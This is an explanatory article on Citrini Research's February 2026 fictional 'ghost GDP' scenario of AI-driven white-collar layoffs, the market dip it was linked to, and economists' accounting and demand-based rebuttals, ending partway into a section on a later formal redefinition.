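# Citrini Research's "ghost GDP" scenario and the market selloff of February 2026

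## The note, its authors and the economic terms it uses

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is a research note about artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy. Citrini Research, a small equity-research firm, published it on the newsletter platform Substack on Sunday, 22 February 2026. Most of the note is a fictional memo from June 2028, titled *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, whose narrator looks back on an American slump. In the story, AI works as well as its makers hoped, and companies replace office workers with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Profits soar, but the people who lost their jobs spend less, and the shortfall grows into a financial crisis. Citrini calls the odd prosperity of the early months "ghost GDP", meaning production that appears in the national accounts "but never circulates through the real economy".

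The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, closed down 1.04% on the Monday (Brady, 2026, *The viral 'Ghost GDP' essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*). Economists soon objected to the note's reasoning. Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, also published a rebuttal (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Market makers are firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares all day.

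### The authors

James van Geelen, who started Citrini in 2023, took degrees in biology and psychology and worked as a paramedic in Los Angeles, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. Accounts differ on whether he attended medical school. According to the biography at Hidden Forces' *Are We About to Enter the First White-Collar Recession?*, a podcast interview from April 2025, he left medical school to go into business, but Fahrutdinov, in *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, cites a Bloomberg report that he was never admitted to one. In both accounts, he built an alternative-medicine company, which a private-equity firm bought in 2018, and invested from then on. He became known for a bet against Silicon Valley Bank, which he announced in late 2022, a few months before the bank collapsed.

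Citrini Research takes its name from *citrinitas*, the alchemists' word for one of the four stages in making the philosopher's stone. By February 2026 it had about ten employees and more than 119,000 subscribers, and claimed that its portfolio had gained over 200% since May 2023. The firm sells trading ideas and promises subscribers that they will "never have to ask" what the trade is, which helps explain why its fictional scenario includes stock tickers.

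The idea for the note came from its co-author, Alap Shah, who posed the question and worked out an answer with Citrini. Citrini then wrote the text, on which van Geelen says he spent 100 hours, and Shah wrote two companion pieces. According to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*, Shah has an economics degree from Harvard and worked as an analyst at the hedge funds Viking Global and Citadel until 2011. He then ran Sentieo, a search platform for financial research that he had co-founded, until 2020. When the note came out, he was chief executive of Littlebird, which makes an AI assistant, and chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management, according to Das (2026) in *Meet Alap Shah*. Lotus is a small investor that reported holdings of $180 million at the end of 2025 and $27 million three months later, according to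 the quarterly filings tabulated in Blarkad's *Lotus Technology Management, LP*. eFinancialCareers pointed out that Littlebird sells the kind of product whose success the scenario assumes, so a critic might accuse Shah of promoting his own investments.

### The memo and how it spread

Citrini clearly labelled the memo as fiction. In the preface, it asks whether optimism about AI could keep proving right and still be bad for share prices, then states, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." The memo has two dates at the top, 22 February 2026 and 30 June 2028. At the end, the narrator drops the pretence, reminds readers that it is still February 2026 and that the S&P 500 is near its record, and closes with "The canary is still alive."

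In between, the text looks much like a factual account. It includes nine invented headlines in capital letters, each with a date and a credible source. In one, dated October 2026, Bloomberg reports that ServiceNow, a maker of business software, is cutting 15% of its staff. In another, dated September 2027, the *Financial Times* reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, has breached the terms of its loans. The text also includes real facts, which readers have to tell apart from the invented ones themselves. A few lines below Zendesk's imaginary default, for example, it mentions the company's actual sale to private-equity investors in 2022 for $10.2 billion.

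The note's caveats apply to the events in the scenario and hardly at all to its premise. Citrini wrote that it was certain some of the scenarios would not come about, and in the next sentence that it was "equally certain" that machine intelligence would continue to accelerate. It did not put a probability on the story as a whole. A week later, the hosts of Odd Lots, a Bloomberg podcast, interviewed van Geelen and introduced the scenario as worth attention even if it was not the most likely outcome.

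The scenario begins in early 2026, when companies start to lay off office workers. Margins widen, profits set records, and by October the S&P 500 is close to 8,000. That month job openings drop below 5.5 million. Early in 2027 consumers start using AI agents to shop for them. The agents look for the lowest price and avoid fees, so companies that depend on those fees lose income. The United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. In the third quarter new claims for unemployment benefit jump to 487,000 and loans to software companies begin to default, and in November the markets crash. On 30 June 2028 unemployment stands at 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak of October 2026. House prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year, and politicians in Washington are still arguing over relief. If prime mortgages fail next, the narrator expects the fall in shares to rival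 the 57% drop of the 2008 financial crisis.

A loop that Citrini calls the displacement spiral drives the scenario. Better AI leads to layoffs, layoffs weaken spending, and companies respond by using more AI to protect their margins. Citrini describes this as a "negative feedback loop", meaning a self-reinforcing loop with bad results, though in engineering the term refers to feedback that steadies a system.

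The note was free to read and spread quickly. On the Monday, Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against subprime mortgages before 2008, shared it on X with the comment "And you think I'm bearish" (Suresh, 2026, *Michael Burry Cites This Interesting Thought Experiment From Citrini Research On AI*). Estimates of its audience on X start at 16 million, from Linas in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial-technology newsletter. Later counts are over 22 million, from Baseline Crypto, and over 23 million, from ArchUp's *June 2028*. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so these figures don't show how many people read the note, which is several thousand words long. Coverage by ArchUp, an architecture website, may be a better sign of how widely it spread.

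The reaction surprised van Geelen, who told Bloomberg that he would not have made the note free if he had known that shares would move. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the dip perhaps the first caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened thousands of listeners despite reminders during the broadcast that it was a drama.

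### GDP and aggregate demand

The dispute over the note depends on a few terms from first-year economics. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of what a country produces in a given period, minus the value of the goods and services used up in producing it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American figure, measures it as production, as income and as spending (BEA, 2025). *Three ways to measure the US economy*, on the FRED Blog, explains that the three measures are in principle equal, because somebody receives whatever a buyer pays for a finished product.

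Suppose a tax-preparation firm sells $1,000 of tax returns to households, pays $650 in wages and keeps $350 as profit. Output, spending and income are each $1,000. The firm then replaces most of its staff with an AI service. It now pays $300 in wages and $100 to the AI company, and keeps $600 as profit. The AI company pays $20 in wages and keeps $80. Statisticians do not add the AI company's $100 to GDP, because the price of the tax returns already includes it. GDP is still $1,000, but total wages have fallen from $650 to $320 and total profits have risen from $350 to $680.

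Textbooks write the spending version as

Y = C + I + G + NX

where Y is GDP, C is consumption (what households buy), I is business investment, G is government purchases, and NX is net exports, or exports minus imports. Consumption is much the largest item, about 70% of the total by Citrini's figure. Imports come off because C, I and G all include foreign goods. If an American company buys $1 million of servers made in Taiwan, I goes up by $1 million, NX goes down by $1 million, and GDP stays where it was. Unemployment benefits and other government transfers are not part of G at all; they enter the sum only when the people who receive them go out and spend, as part of C.

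The three measures come out at different times. BEA publishes its first estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends, when it has only spending data. Figures for wages and profits typically follow with the second estimate, so readers of the first estimate cannot yet see how the income was divided.

Nominal GDP measures output at current prices. Real GDP adjusts for inflation to show whether output itself has grown. *What Is Gross Domestic Product?* (Callen, 2008), published by the International Monetary Fund, explains the adjustment. If nominal GDP rises by 6% while prices rise by 4%, real GDP has grown by about 2%. In Citrini's scenario, nominal GDP grows at mid-to-high single-digit rates during the 2026 boom, and real GDP falls for two consecutive quarters in the 2027 recession. The difference matters more than usual in a scenario about AI because cheap machine labor could push prices down,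 and nominal GDP might then stay flat while the country produced more.

Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output, the same four items as on the right-hand side of the equation. Demand can fall short even though spending and output are equal by definition, because I includes changes in inventories. When goods go unsold, statisticians record them as investment by the company that holds them, so spending still equals output. But the company didn't want that stock, so it orders or produces less, perhaps with fewer workers, until output falls to what buyers will take. Most services can't be stored, so an accountant without clients produces nothing.

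### The labor share and the marginal propensity to consume

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers, with most of the rest going to owners of capital. At the imaginary tax firm and its AI supplier, it falls from 65% to 32%. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines the official American measure as the compensation of workers in a sector divided by that sector's output in current dollars. Before the note came out, Fortune (2026) reported in January that this measure was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs website.

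The fall continued after publication. GDN Online reported 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, and FRED's figure for the third quarter is 1.6% below its level a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises these numbers, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The long decline began well before AI agents were available. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad among its causes, and automation, and potentially AI, as more recent ones.

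In Citrini's own series, labor's share of GDP falls from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, and then to 46% by 2028 in the fictional scenario. The official measure is a share of nonfarm business output rather than of GDP, but it took some seventy years to fall about eleven points, far slower than the scenario's drop of ten points in four years.

Whether such a shift hurts demand depends on how much each group spends out of its income. The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that its recipient spends on consumption. Someone who gets $100 more and spends $80 of it has a propensity of 0.8. The propensity is generally higher among poorer households. *Estimating the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, a Boston Fed paper using a survey of American families from 1999 to 2013, found that it was lower among wealthier households. Equitable Growth's *Wealth inequality and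 the marginal propensity to consume*, however, describes wealth relative to income as the most important factor. A family with a large salary, a house and little cash may spend nearly all of an extra dollar, and may have to cut back sharply when it loses income. Some of the professionals who lose their jobs in Citrini's scenario would fit that description, though Citrini assumes that their savings will support them for two or three quarters.

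This measure is different from a group's share of all spending. Citrini says the top 10% of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, but they could do so while saving much of each extra dollar, because their incomes are so large. There is some evidence that the distribution of money affects the economy as a whole. In a Federal Reserve note, Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025) found that as wealth became more concentrated, households spent less on average out of each dollar of wealth, which they think helps to explain the weak recovery after the 2007–09 recession. However, their result concerns wealth, and Citrini's note is mainly about wages.

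At the tax firm and its supplier, $330 moved from wages to profits. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 40 cents, consumption falls by $165. GDP also falls unless investment, government purchases or net exports rise enough to offset this.

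## How the scenario turns AI agents into layoffs and lower spending

In the scenario, money begins to move from wages to profits in the software industry. AI coding tools improve sharply in late 2025, and Citrini Research supposes that a competent developer using one can rebuild the core of a mid-sized business application within weeks. Most companies have settled their 2026 software budgets by then, so little happens until the mid-year reviews. That summer, a procurement manager at a large company meets a software salesperson who expects a routine 5% price increase. The manager mentions talks with OpenAI about building a replacement, and the vendor renews the contract at a 30% discount. A believable threat to replace the software is enough to bring down the price. Vendors of simpler products, such as Asana and Zapier, do worse, and new competitors with hardly any staff undercut the established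 vendors.

ServiceNow also loses business, but for a different reason: it charges clients for each employee who uses its software. When large clients cut 15% of their staff, they also cancel 15% of their licenses. In the scenario's fictional report for the third quarter of 2026, growth in ServiceNow's new contracts slows from 23% to 14%, and its shares fall 18%. A vendor that lost 15% of its licenses and also gave the 30% discount would keep 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%, of its income from those clients.

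ServiceNow responds as its clients did, by cutting staff and spending the savings on AI. Citrini contrasts this with Kodak and Blockbuster, which resisted new technology and slowly lost their customers. In the scenario, the threatened companies adopt AI fastest because their shares have fallen by 40–60% and their boards want a response. Each choice makes sense for the company making it, but its layoffs reduce other companies' sales.

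Even some critics of the note accept this part of it. The economist Brian Albrecht calls the ServiceNow story "well observed" in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), his reply to Citrini in his newsletter, Economic Forces. He objects to the leap from a few companies to the whole economy, since the revenue ServiceNow loses is money its clients save. Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (2026) rewrites the scenario with a happy ending, in which the procurement manager uses the discount to hire three people for a new market. Which of these two fictional stories is more realistic depends on whether companies with lower costs mostly expand or mostly keep the savings.

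### AI budgets when demand is weak

Citrini assumes that companies keep some of what they save on payroll and spend the rest on more AI. In its example, a company that spends $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI later spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Half of the $30 million saved on payroll pays for the extra AI, and the other half becomes profit if sales hold up. Total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million even though the AI budget quadruples.

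This is why Citrini thinks weak demand would not slow spending on AI. Companies usually put off building a new factory when sales fall, because it costs money now and brings in sales later, but AI that replaces staff lowers costs almost at once. If the company in the example has sales of $120 million a year, its profit is $15 million before the switch and $30 million after. If a recession then cuts its sales by $10 million, it still makes a profit of $20 million, compared with $5 million if it had kept its staff, so the recession gives it no reason to switch back.

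The reasoning works better for companies that buy AI than for those that build it. In the note, the big cloud companies still spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centers. In *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*, a reply from the investment adviser Carson Group, Sonu Varghese asks where that money would come from. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their cash from advertising, and advertisers have little reason to pay for the attention of people who can't afford to buy anything. The substitution also has a limit. In Citrini's example, each extra dollar of AI replaces two dollars of payroll, so a company that replaced its entire staff would spend $55 million on AI and have no payroll left to cut.

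The example also fits badly with a later passage, in which an AI agent in 2028 does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. At that price, a company could replace product managers who cost $30 million a year for about $400,000 a year, rather than the $15 million in the example. AI may get cheaper between the two dates, but then AI budgets would keep growing only if companies found far more work for AI to do.

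Few real companies spend on this scale. If each employee in the example costs $200,000 a year, the company shrinks from 500 people to 350, and its AI spending rises from about $830 to about $4,760 per employee per month. Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, reported figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The top 1% of firms spent $7,500 per employee per month on AI, and the median firm spent $11.38.

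Some heavy users of AI have found that its cost comes on top of payroll instead of replacing it. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that his team spends far more on computing than on employees, according to *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026). By April, Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for all of 2026. Uber then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, after one of its executives said that the productivity gains did not clearly justify the cost (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Companies do cut back on AI when it fails to pay for itself, but Uber's engineers were using AI in their jobs, and a company that had already replaced its engineers with AI would find it harder to cap spending.

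### From lost salaries to lower spending

The layoffs matter to the wider economy because, by Citrini's figures, white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, such as restaurant meals and vacations. Against the common objection that technology creates new jobs as it destroys old ones, Citrini argues that AI keeps improving at the very work that displaced people would turn to. Citrini says earlier technologies created jobs that needed people, as when the cash machine made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. In the scenario, AI creates some jobs, but it makes dozens of roles obsolete for each new one, and the new ones pay much less.

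In the scenario, many of the people who lose their jobs end up in worse ones. A senior product manager at Salesforce who earned $180,000 a year searches for six months, then starts driving for Uber for $45,000. Citrini imagines "a few hundred thousand workers" making similar moves and pushing down pay for existing drivers.

The direct loss is smaller than it seems from the story. If 300,000 people each lost $135,000 a year, their combined loss would be about $40 billion, or 0.2% of consumer spending. That percentage uses Albrecht's figure of $28 trillion for American output and Citrini's 70% consumer share, which put consumer spending at a little under $20 trillion. The new drivers would also count as employed in official statistics. Unemployment was 4.28% when Citadel Securities (2026) replied to the note, and nine or ten million more people would have to be out of work for it to reach 10.2%.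 Most of those job losses would have to come from the later rounds of the spiral.

Citrini expects spending to fall late, because high earners who lose their jobs can live on their savings for a while, whereas a laid-off factory worker cuts back within a week or so. In the scenario, professionals who still have jobs start saving more in early 2027 because they fear being laid off next. The delay is plausible, but it makes the scenario harder to test, because strong consumer spending in any one quarter is compatible with it.

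How far spending would eventually fall depends on how much high earners spend, and estimates of that differ by a factor of two. Citrini claims that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, has a similar estimate of 49.2% for the second quarter of 2025, reported in Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). Zandi estimates how much each income group saves and treats the rest of its disposable income as spending. Horwich (2026) compared his result with other measures, including a household survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in the Minneapolis Fed article *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*

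| Estimate | Top 10% of earners | Top 20% of earners |
|---|---|---|
| The note | more than 50% | about 65% |
| Moody's Analytics | 49.2% (second quarter of 2025) | 59% (third quarter of 2025) |
| Dallas Fed | no figure | 57% (average, 2020–2025) |
| BLS household survey | 23% (2024) | no figure |
| Experimental government series | 25.7% (2023) | no figure |

The survey captures less than 60% of the consumption in the national accounts and probably misses many of the very rich. The experimental series, which combines the survey with the national accounts, still gives a figure about half of Zandi's. Zandi told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that he "wouldn't die on the hill" of a 45% share for the top tenth, but would defend his finding that the share has risen over three decades. The experimental series contradicts that finding too, since it shows a share of 26.3% in 2000. The gap was still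 widening in 2026 by Zandi's method. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending by the top fifth had grown 4% in a year after inflation, while spending by everyone else had not grown.

Even if Citrini's estimated shares of spending are right, layoffs would affect only part of the top tenth's spending. That group includes business owners and investors, and Horwich points out that the richest households pay for much of their spending out of wealth. In the scenario, that wealth grows until the stock market peaks in October 2026.

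### Does a 2% loss of jobs cut spending by 3–4%?

Citrini claims that a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by something like 3–4%. Its own figures do not produce that result. If white-collar workers account for 75% of discretionary spending, and 2% of them stop such spending altogether, the total falls by

0.02 × 75% = 1.5%.

If they only halve it, the total falls by 0.75%.

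The people who lose their jobs might have been unusually big spenders. To account for the whole 3–4% drop in discretionary spending, they would have had to spend 2 to 2.7 times as much as the average white-collar worker and then stop entirely. Alternatively, the 98% of white-collar workers who keep their jobs might cut back out of fear. They make up 73.5% of discretionary spending, so cutting theirs by 2–3.4% would produce the missing 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. A cut of that size seems plausible for people who have watched their colleagues lose their jobs.

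Citrini's figure is therefore possible, but more than half of it may have to come from people whose income has not changed. They can start spending again if the layoffs slow. Citrini calls the damage to spending structural, which fits the manager who now drives for Uber better than it fits her former colleagues.

### Falling prices and comparative advantage

Citrini says the spiral has "no natural brake". A self-reinforcing loop can still stop if each round is smaller than the one before. If every 100 layoffs reduce spending enough to cause 50 more, and those 50 cause another 25, the total levels off near 200. Economists have since modeled the spiral formally, but the first replies focused on what might make the rounds shrink.

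Albrecht counters that when AI makes a service cheaper to supply, its price falls, people buy more of it, and they have money left over for other things. Varghese writes in Carson Group's reply that if delivery costs less, he can buy another order of egg rolls, and somebody in the restaurant has to make them.

The strength of this brake depends on how much of their savings companies pass on to customers. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners 40 cents, as with the tax firm earlier, the workers at the company that cut its payroll by $30 million buy $27 million less. If the owners of the company and of its AI supplier each gain $15 million, together they buy $12 million more, so purchases fall by $15 million overall. But if competition forces the company to pass its $15 million on to customers through lower prices, and they spend 90 cents of each dollar they save, purchases fall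 by $7.5 million. That is half as much, even before anyone invests more or hires people to meet the new demand.

American companies have usually shared productivity gains with workers. Varghese finds that real wages rose faster than usual during the strong productivity growth of 1996–2004 and 2023–2024. In the first three quarters of 2025, however, almost all of the gain went to profit margins, the pattern Citrini assumes. Varghese warns that nine months of data prove little.

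A defender of the note could reply that lower prices do the least for people who have lost the most income. In Bloch's optimistic version, a standard of living that used to cost $100,000 costs $85,000 by 2027. The former product manager's $45,000 would then buy what about $53,000 used to buy, which is still less than a third of her old salary. If she has a fixed-rate mortgage, her payments wouldn't fall with prices.

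Albrecht's other argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that people and countries gain by doing the work for which they give up the least other work. Suppose an AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at in-person care. The AI can do an hour's worth of human care in six minutes, but in that time it could do 10 hours' worth of human coding. A person who provides the same care gives up only one hour of coding. If the person moves from coding to care for an hour and the AI moves from care to coding for six minutes, the amount of care stays the same and the two together produce nine more hours' worth of human coding.

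So there is useful work for people even when AI is better at everything, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee what that work will pay. The principle depends on the AI's time being scarce, and a company that needs more of it may be able to run another copy. If a copy costs $2 an hour and does the care work of ten people equally well, nobody has a financial reason to pay a person more than 20 cents an hour for that work. Real care workers are safer, because patients often want a human being and most AI systems can't provide physical care. But Albrecht accepts that wages may fall, and regards lower pay as the adjustment that keeps people competitive. Citrini's product manager has made that adjustment by driving for Uber at a quarter of her former salary. Comparative advantage explains why she still has work and is consistent with her earning so much less.

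The principle also doesn't guarantee a quick move to another job. She spent six months looking for work, and she might need years of training to become a nurse. Albrecht concedes that the transition will be painful for real people. In Bloch's version she escapes it by building a compliance tool for small healthcare practices in three weeks. She has 200 paying customers within four months, and within eight she earns more than Salesforce paid her. To match her Salesforce pay with 200 customers, she would need about $900 a year from each, which is a believable price for business software. But Bloch keeps Citrini's premise that a competent developer can copy such products in weeks, so competitors could copy hers too.

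### The pace of adoption and the cost of computing

Frank Flight, who wrote Citadel Securities' reply, doubts that all this could happen by 2028. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Even if AI improves itself at a growing rate, adoption might not speed up in the same way, because companies have to reorganize their work and deal with regulators. Flight cites a survey in which the share of Americans who used AI daily at work stayed roughly flat, and notes that job postings for software engineers rose 11% in a year.

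Albrecht makes the same point with an anecdote about someone in healthcare who had recently told him about SharePoint, a Microsoft document-sharing product more than twenty years old, as an exciting new technology. The median company's $11.38 a month suggests that many others are also slow to adopt new technology. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argued that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work, although jobs will change radically.

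However, an S-curve has a steep middle, and nobody can tell from its shape alone when that part will begin. Employment figures are a better test of replacement than the survey, which counts people who use AI at work and so leaves out anyone who has lost their job to an agent.

Flight expects AI to complement workers in many areas, making them more productive and so more worth employing, as Microsoft Office did for office staff. He accepts that labor's share of income could collapse if companies could replace nearly all their workers at a stable cost. His conditions for a lasting slump include this near-total replacement and a government that does nothing. An ordinary deep recession doesn't require replacement on that scale. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 without AI as a cause, though that slump ended, while Citrini describes one that feeds on itself. Flight and Albrecht also object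 on national accounting grounds, but this objection concerns the idea of ghost GDP more than the layoffs.

Flight also argues that the cost of computing limits automation. Replacing white-collar workers would take far more computing power than companies use now, so a rush to automate would drive up its price. Once AI cost more than a person for a given task, companies would stop automating that task.

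Prices have so far moved strongly the other way. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did so for $0.0004. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score; two years later, the decline has slowed to about fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and an office job involves much more than answering exam questions.

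Uber can have overspent its AI budget even though AI prices are falling. The 2025 paper *The Price of Progress* found that a given level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold. A company that always wants the best model can therefore pay more every year. Many companies also now pay for AI by use instead of buying fixed licenses, and Daly (2026), in *Why AI Spending Is Soaring*, gives this as a reason for their rising bills. Citrini's spiral needs AI to do a particular job for less than the employee's salary, so the falling price of a given level of performance matters more than the rising cost of the best models, provided that a cheap model is good enough for the job.

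There were some signs of the scarcity that Flight had in mind. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17–21% from 1 October 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). That increase is small compared with a 13-fold annual fall in the cost of a given result. The supply of chips is also growing fast. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, estimated that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run enough of the best agents, day and night, to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If only a fifth of the chips did paid work for customers, the range would be 28 to 140 million. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

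These are hours of running time, and an agent's hour may be worth more or less than a person's. Slow construction of data centers could also delay the chips' use. Still, the estimate is a reason to doubt that a shortage of computing power would stop the spiral before 2028. Li and Bye think that the builders may instead end up with more agents than anyone wants to pay for. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that by late November sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling. This suggests that, at least then, AI companies lacked customers more than chips.

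## The ghost GDP claim and the accounting objection to it

Citrini Research illustrates ghost GDP with a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that takes over the work of 10,000 office workers in midtown Manhattan. In the scenario, GDP still includes the output, but the money no longer circulates, because the workers used to spend their pay, while machines, according to Citrini, spend nothing on discretionary goods. By June 2028, labor's share of GDP has dropped from 56% to 46%, and the narrator complains that output is no longer "routing through households on the way back to firms". The phrase refers to the circular flow of income, a textbook diagram in which firms pay households for work and households spend the money on what firms make.

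By "ghost GDP," Citrini could mean that some of the income from production vanishes, so that GDP grows while nobody has more to spend. It could also mean only that income moves from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who spend less. The economists who replied in February mostly attacked the idea of vanishing income, which is impossible. But income can move from workers to owners, and that shift is enough to cause the recession in Citrini's scenario.

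### All output is somebody's income

Albrecht argues in Economic Forces that ghost GDP is "not a thing". Somebody owns the cluster in North Dakota, sells what it produces and receives the revenue. If labor's share of income falls by ten points, capital owners' share rises by ten. Owners spend part of the money and save the rest, and their savings finance investment, including the hundreds of billions of dollars that cloud companies spend on data centers in the note's scenario. Albrecht adds that GDP cannot rise while every component of spending falls, because GDP is their sum.

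Flight made the same argument for Citadel Securities. If real GDP is growing, consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports must be growing. For AI to cause a lasting contraction, wages would have to fall without an offsetting rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. Flight accepted that owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do, but pointed out that they still spend some of it.

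*The Citrini effect* (The Economist, 2026) traces the dispute back two centuries. In the early 1800s, British industrial output was surging while many workers had no jobs. The economists David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus argued over whether a country could produce too much of everything at once, which they called a general glut. Ricardo thought it impossible. A farmer grows food to exchange it for cloth, so whatever people produce gives them the means to buy something else. One industry might produce too much and lay off its workers, but its customers would then have more to spend elsewhere. Economists call this reasoning Say's law. John Maynard Keynes later identified the gap in it: a firm can sell its product and then hold on to the cash.

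Gerard MacDonell, the founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, also invoked Say's law. Cingari (2026), in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, quotes him as saying that income from production must go to someone "who is likely to spend it". The accounting identity doesn't establish that the recipient is likely to spend the income, because spending depends on behavior. When people don't spend their income, the identity still holds, but at a lower level of output.

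### A worked example

In an illustrative economy that produces 100, workers receive 56 and owners receive 44. Workers spend 90 cents of every dollar and owners spend 40 cents, so consumption is 50.4 + 17.6 = 68, close to the American proportion. Investment, government purchases and net exports make up the other 32. If labor's share falls by ten points, workers spend 9 less, owners spend 4 more, and consumption falls by 5.

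| | Before the shift | Other spending rises by 5 | Other spending does not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 86.5 |
| Workers' income | 56 | 46 | 39.8 |
| Owners' income | 44 | 54 | 46.7 |
| Consumption | 68 | 63 | 54.5 |
| Investment, government purchases and net exports | 32 | 37 | 32 |

If businesses invest 5 more, perhaps in data centers, output stays at 100. Consumption is about 7% lower, so households might well feel they were in a recession that GDP did not show. This is the closest the accounts allow to ghost GDP, but the 5 no longer spent on consumption has gone into real buildings and machines.

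If nothing replaces the lost consumption, companies cut production by 5. That lowers wages and profits, so people spend about 3 less and companies cut production again. The cuts get smaller each round until output settles at 86.5. Output, income and spending are equal at that level, just as they were at 100, so the identity doesn't prevent the fall. Owners' income still rises from 44 to 46.7. A real economy would fall much less, because the example leaves out taxes, unemployment benefits, interest rates and falling prices, which can all cushion a slump.

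Consumption falls in the example as long as owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers would have spent. Lichtenberg, summarizing Citadel's argument for Fortune, wrote that the scenario requires owners to spend none of their extra income. Flight did not go that far, and in the example consumption falls even though owners spend 40 cents of each dollar. Krugman's condition is also stricter than necessary. He thought AI could cause a recession only if the people and companies who lost from it had so much debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, and he saw no evidence of that. Heavy debts would make the slump worse, but the workers in the example have none and still cut their spending by more than twice what the owners add.

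Krugman and the other critics could answer that the owners' savings are invested. This is the strongest part of their case, but it depends on how much investment grows. On Albrecht's figure of $28 trillion for American output, a gap of 5% is $1.4 trillion a year. Flight put investment in AI at $650 billion in early 2026, about 2% of GDP. In the note's scenario, the big cloud companies spend $600–800 billion a year in 2027. The two figures may not cover the same companies, but if they are comparable, investment in AI grows by at most $150 billion. That is about a tenth of the increase needed to fill the gap, assuming most of the shift in income comes after the layoffs begin in early 2026.

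Albrecht calls this investment the opposite of a collapse in demand. But it can offset a fall in consumption only by growing, so it would not help if it leveled off, even at a high level. Some of the money also buys imported chips and servers, which add nothing to American GDP. Other companies would have to invest much more to make up the difference, while their customers were cutting back.

### How far the objection reaches into the note

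Each stage of the scenario is compatible with the national accounts, because GDP never grows while all spending falls. GDP grows during the boom of 2026, when investment in AI is strong and laid-off professionals still have savings to spend. Real GDP shrinks only in 2027. Consumption can drop while investment rises, and GDP falls if the drop in consumption is larger than the rise in investment.

The Economist accepts that a slump of this kind could happen in theory. It says that if the owners of AI companies hoarded their cash, unemployment would rise, but GDP would fall instead of surging as in the note. This objection overlooks that GDP surges before the slump in Citrini's scenario. The Economist's doubt that owners would hoard cash is a stronger objection, because in early 2026 AI companies were desperate for cash to build data centers and many investors worried that they would run out.

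The objection does apply to the passage about June 2028. Unemployment is above 10% by then, yet the narrator says of the economy's production, "The output is still there." If so, somebody is buying it, because an AI system's work adds nothing to GDP if nobody pays for it. Citrini gives no GDP figure for 2028, so the narrator can describe both a deep slump and undiminished output without reconciling them.

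Accounting also can't settle why companies would keep investing. Albrecht quotes another critic, Steinberg, who observes that investing in AI makes sense only if people have the income to buy what it produces. Companies could keep building data centers for a year or two in the hope of future customers, as they have in past booms, so this objection doesn't rule out the events of 2027, but it makes the scenario harder to believe the longer it runs.

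### Chen's redefinition

In March 2026 Xupeng Chen, an electrical engineer at New York University, tried to give ghost GDP a precise meaning. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a paper that also models the displacement spiral, defines it as

ghost GDP = growth rate of output − growth rate of labor income.

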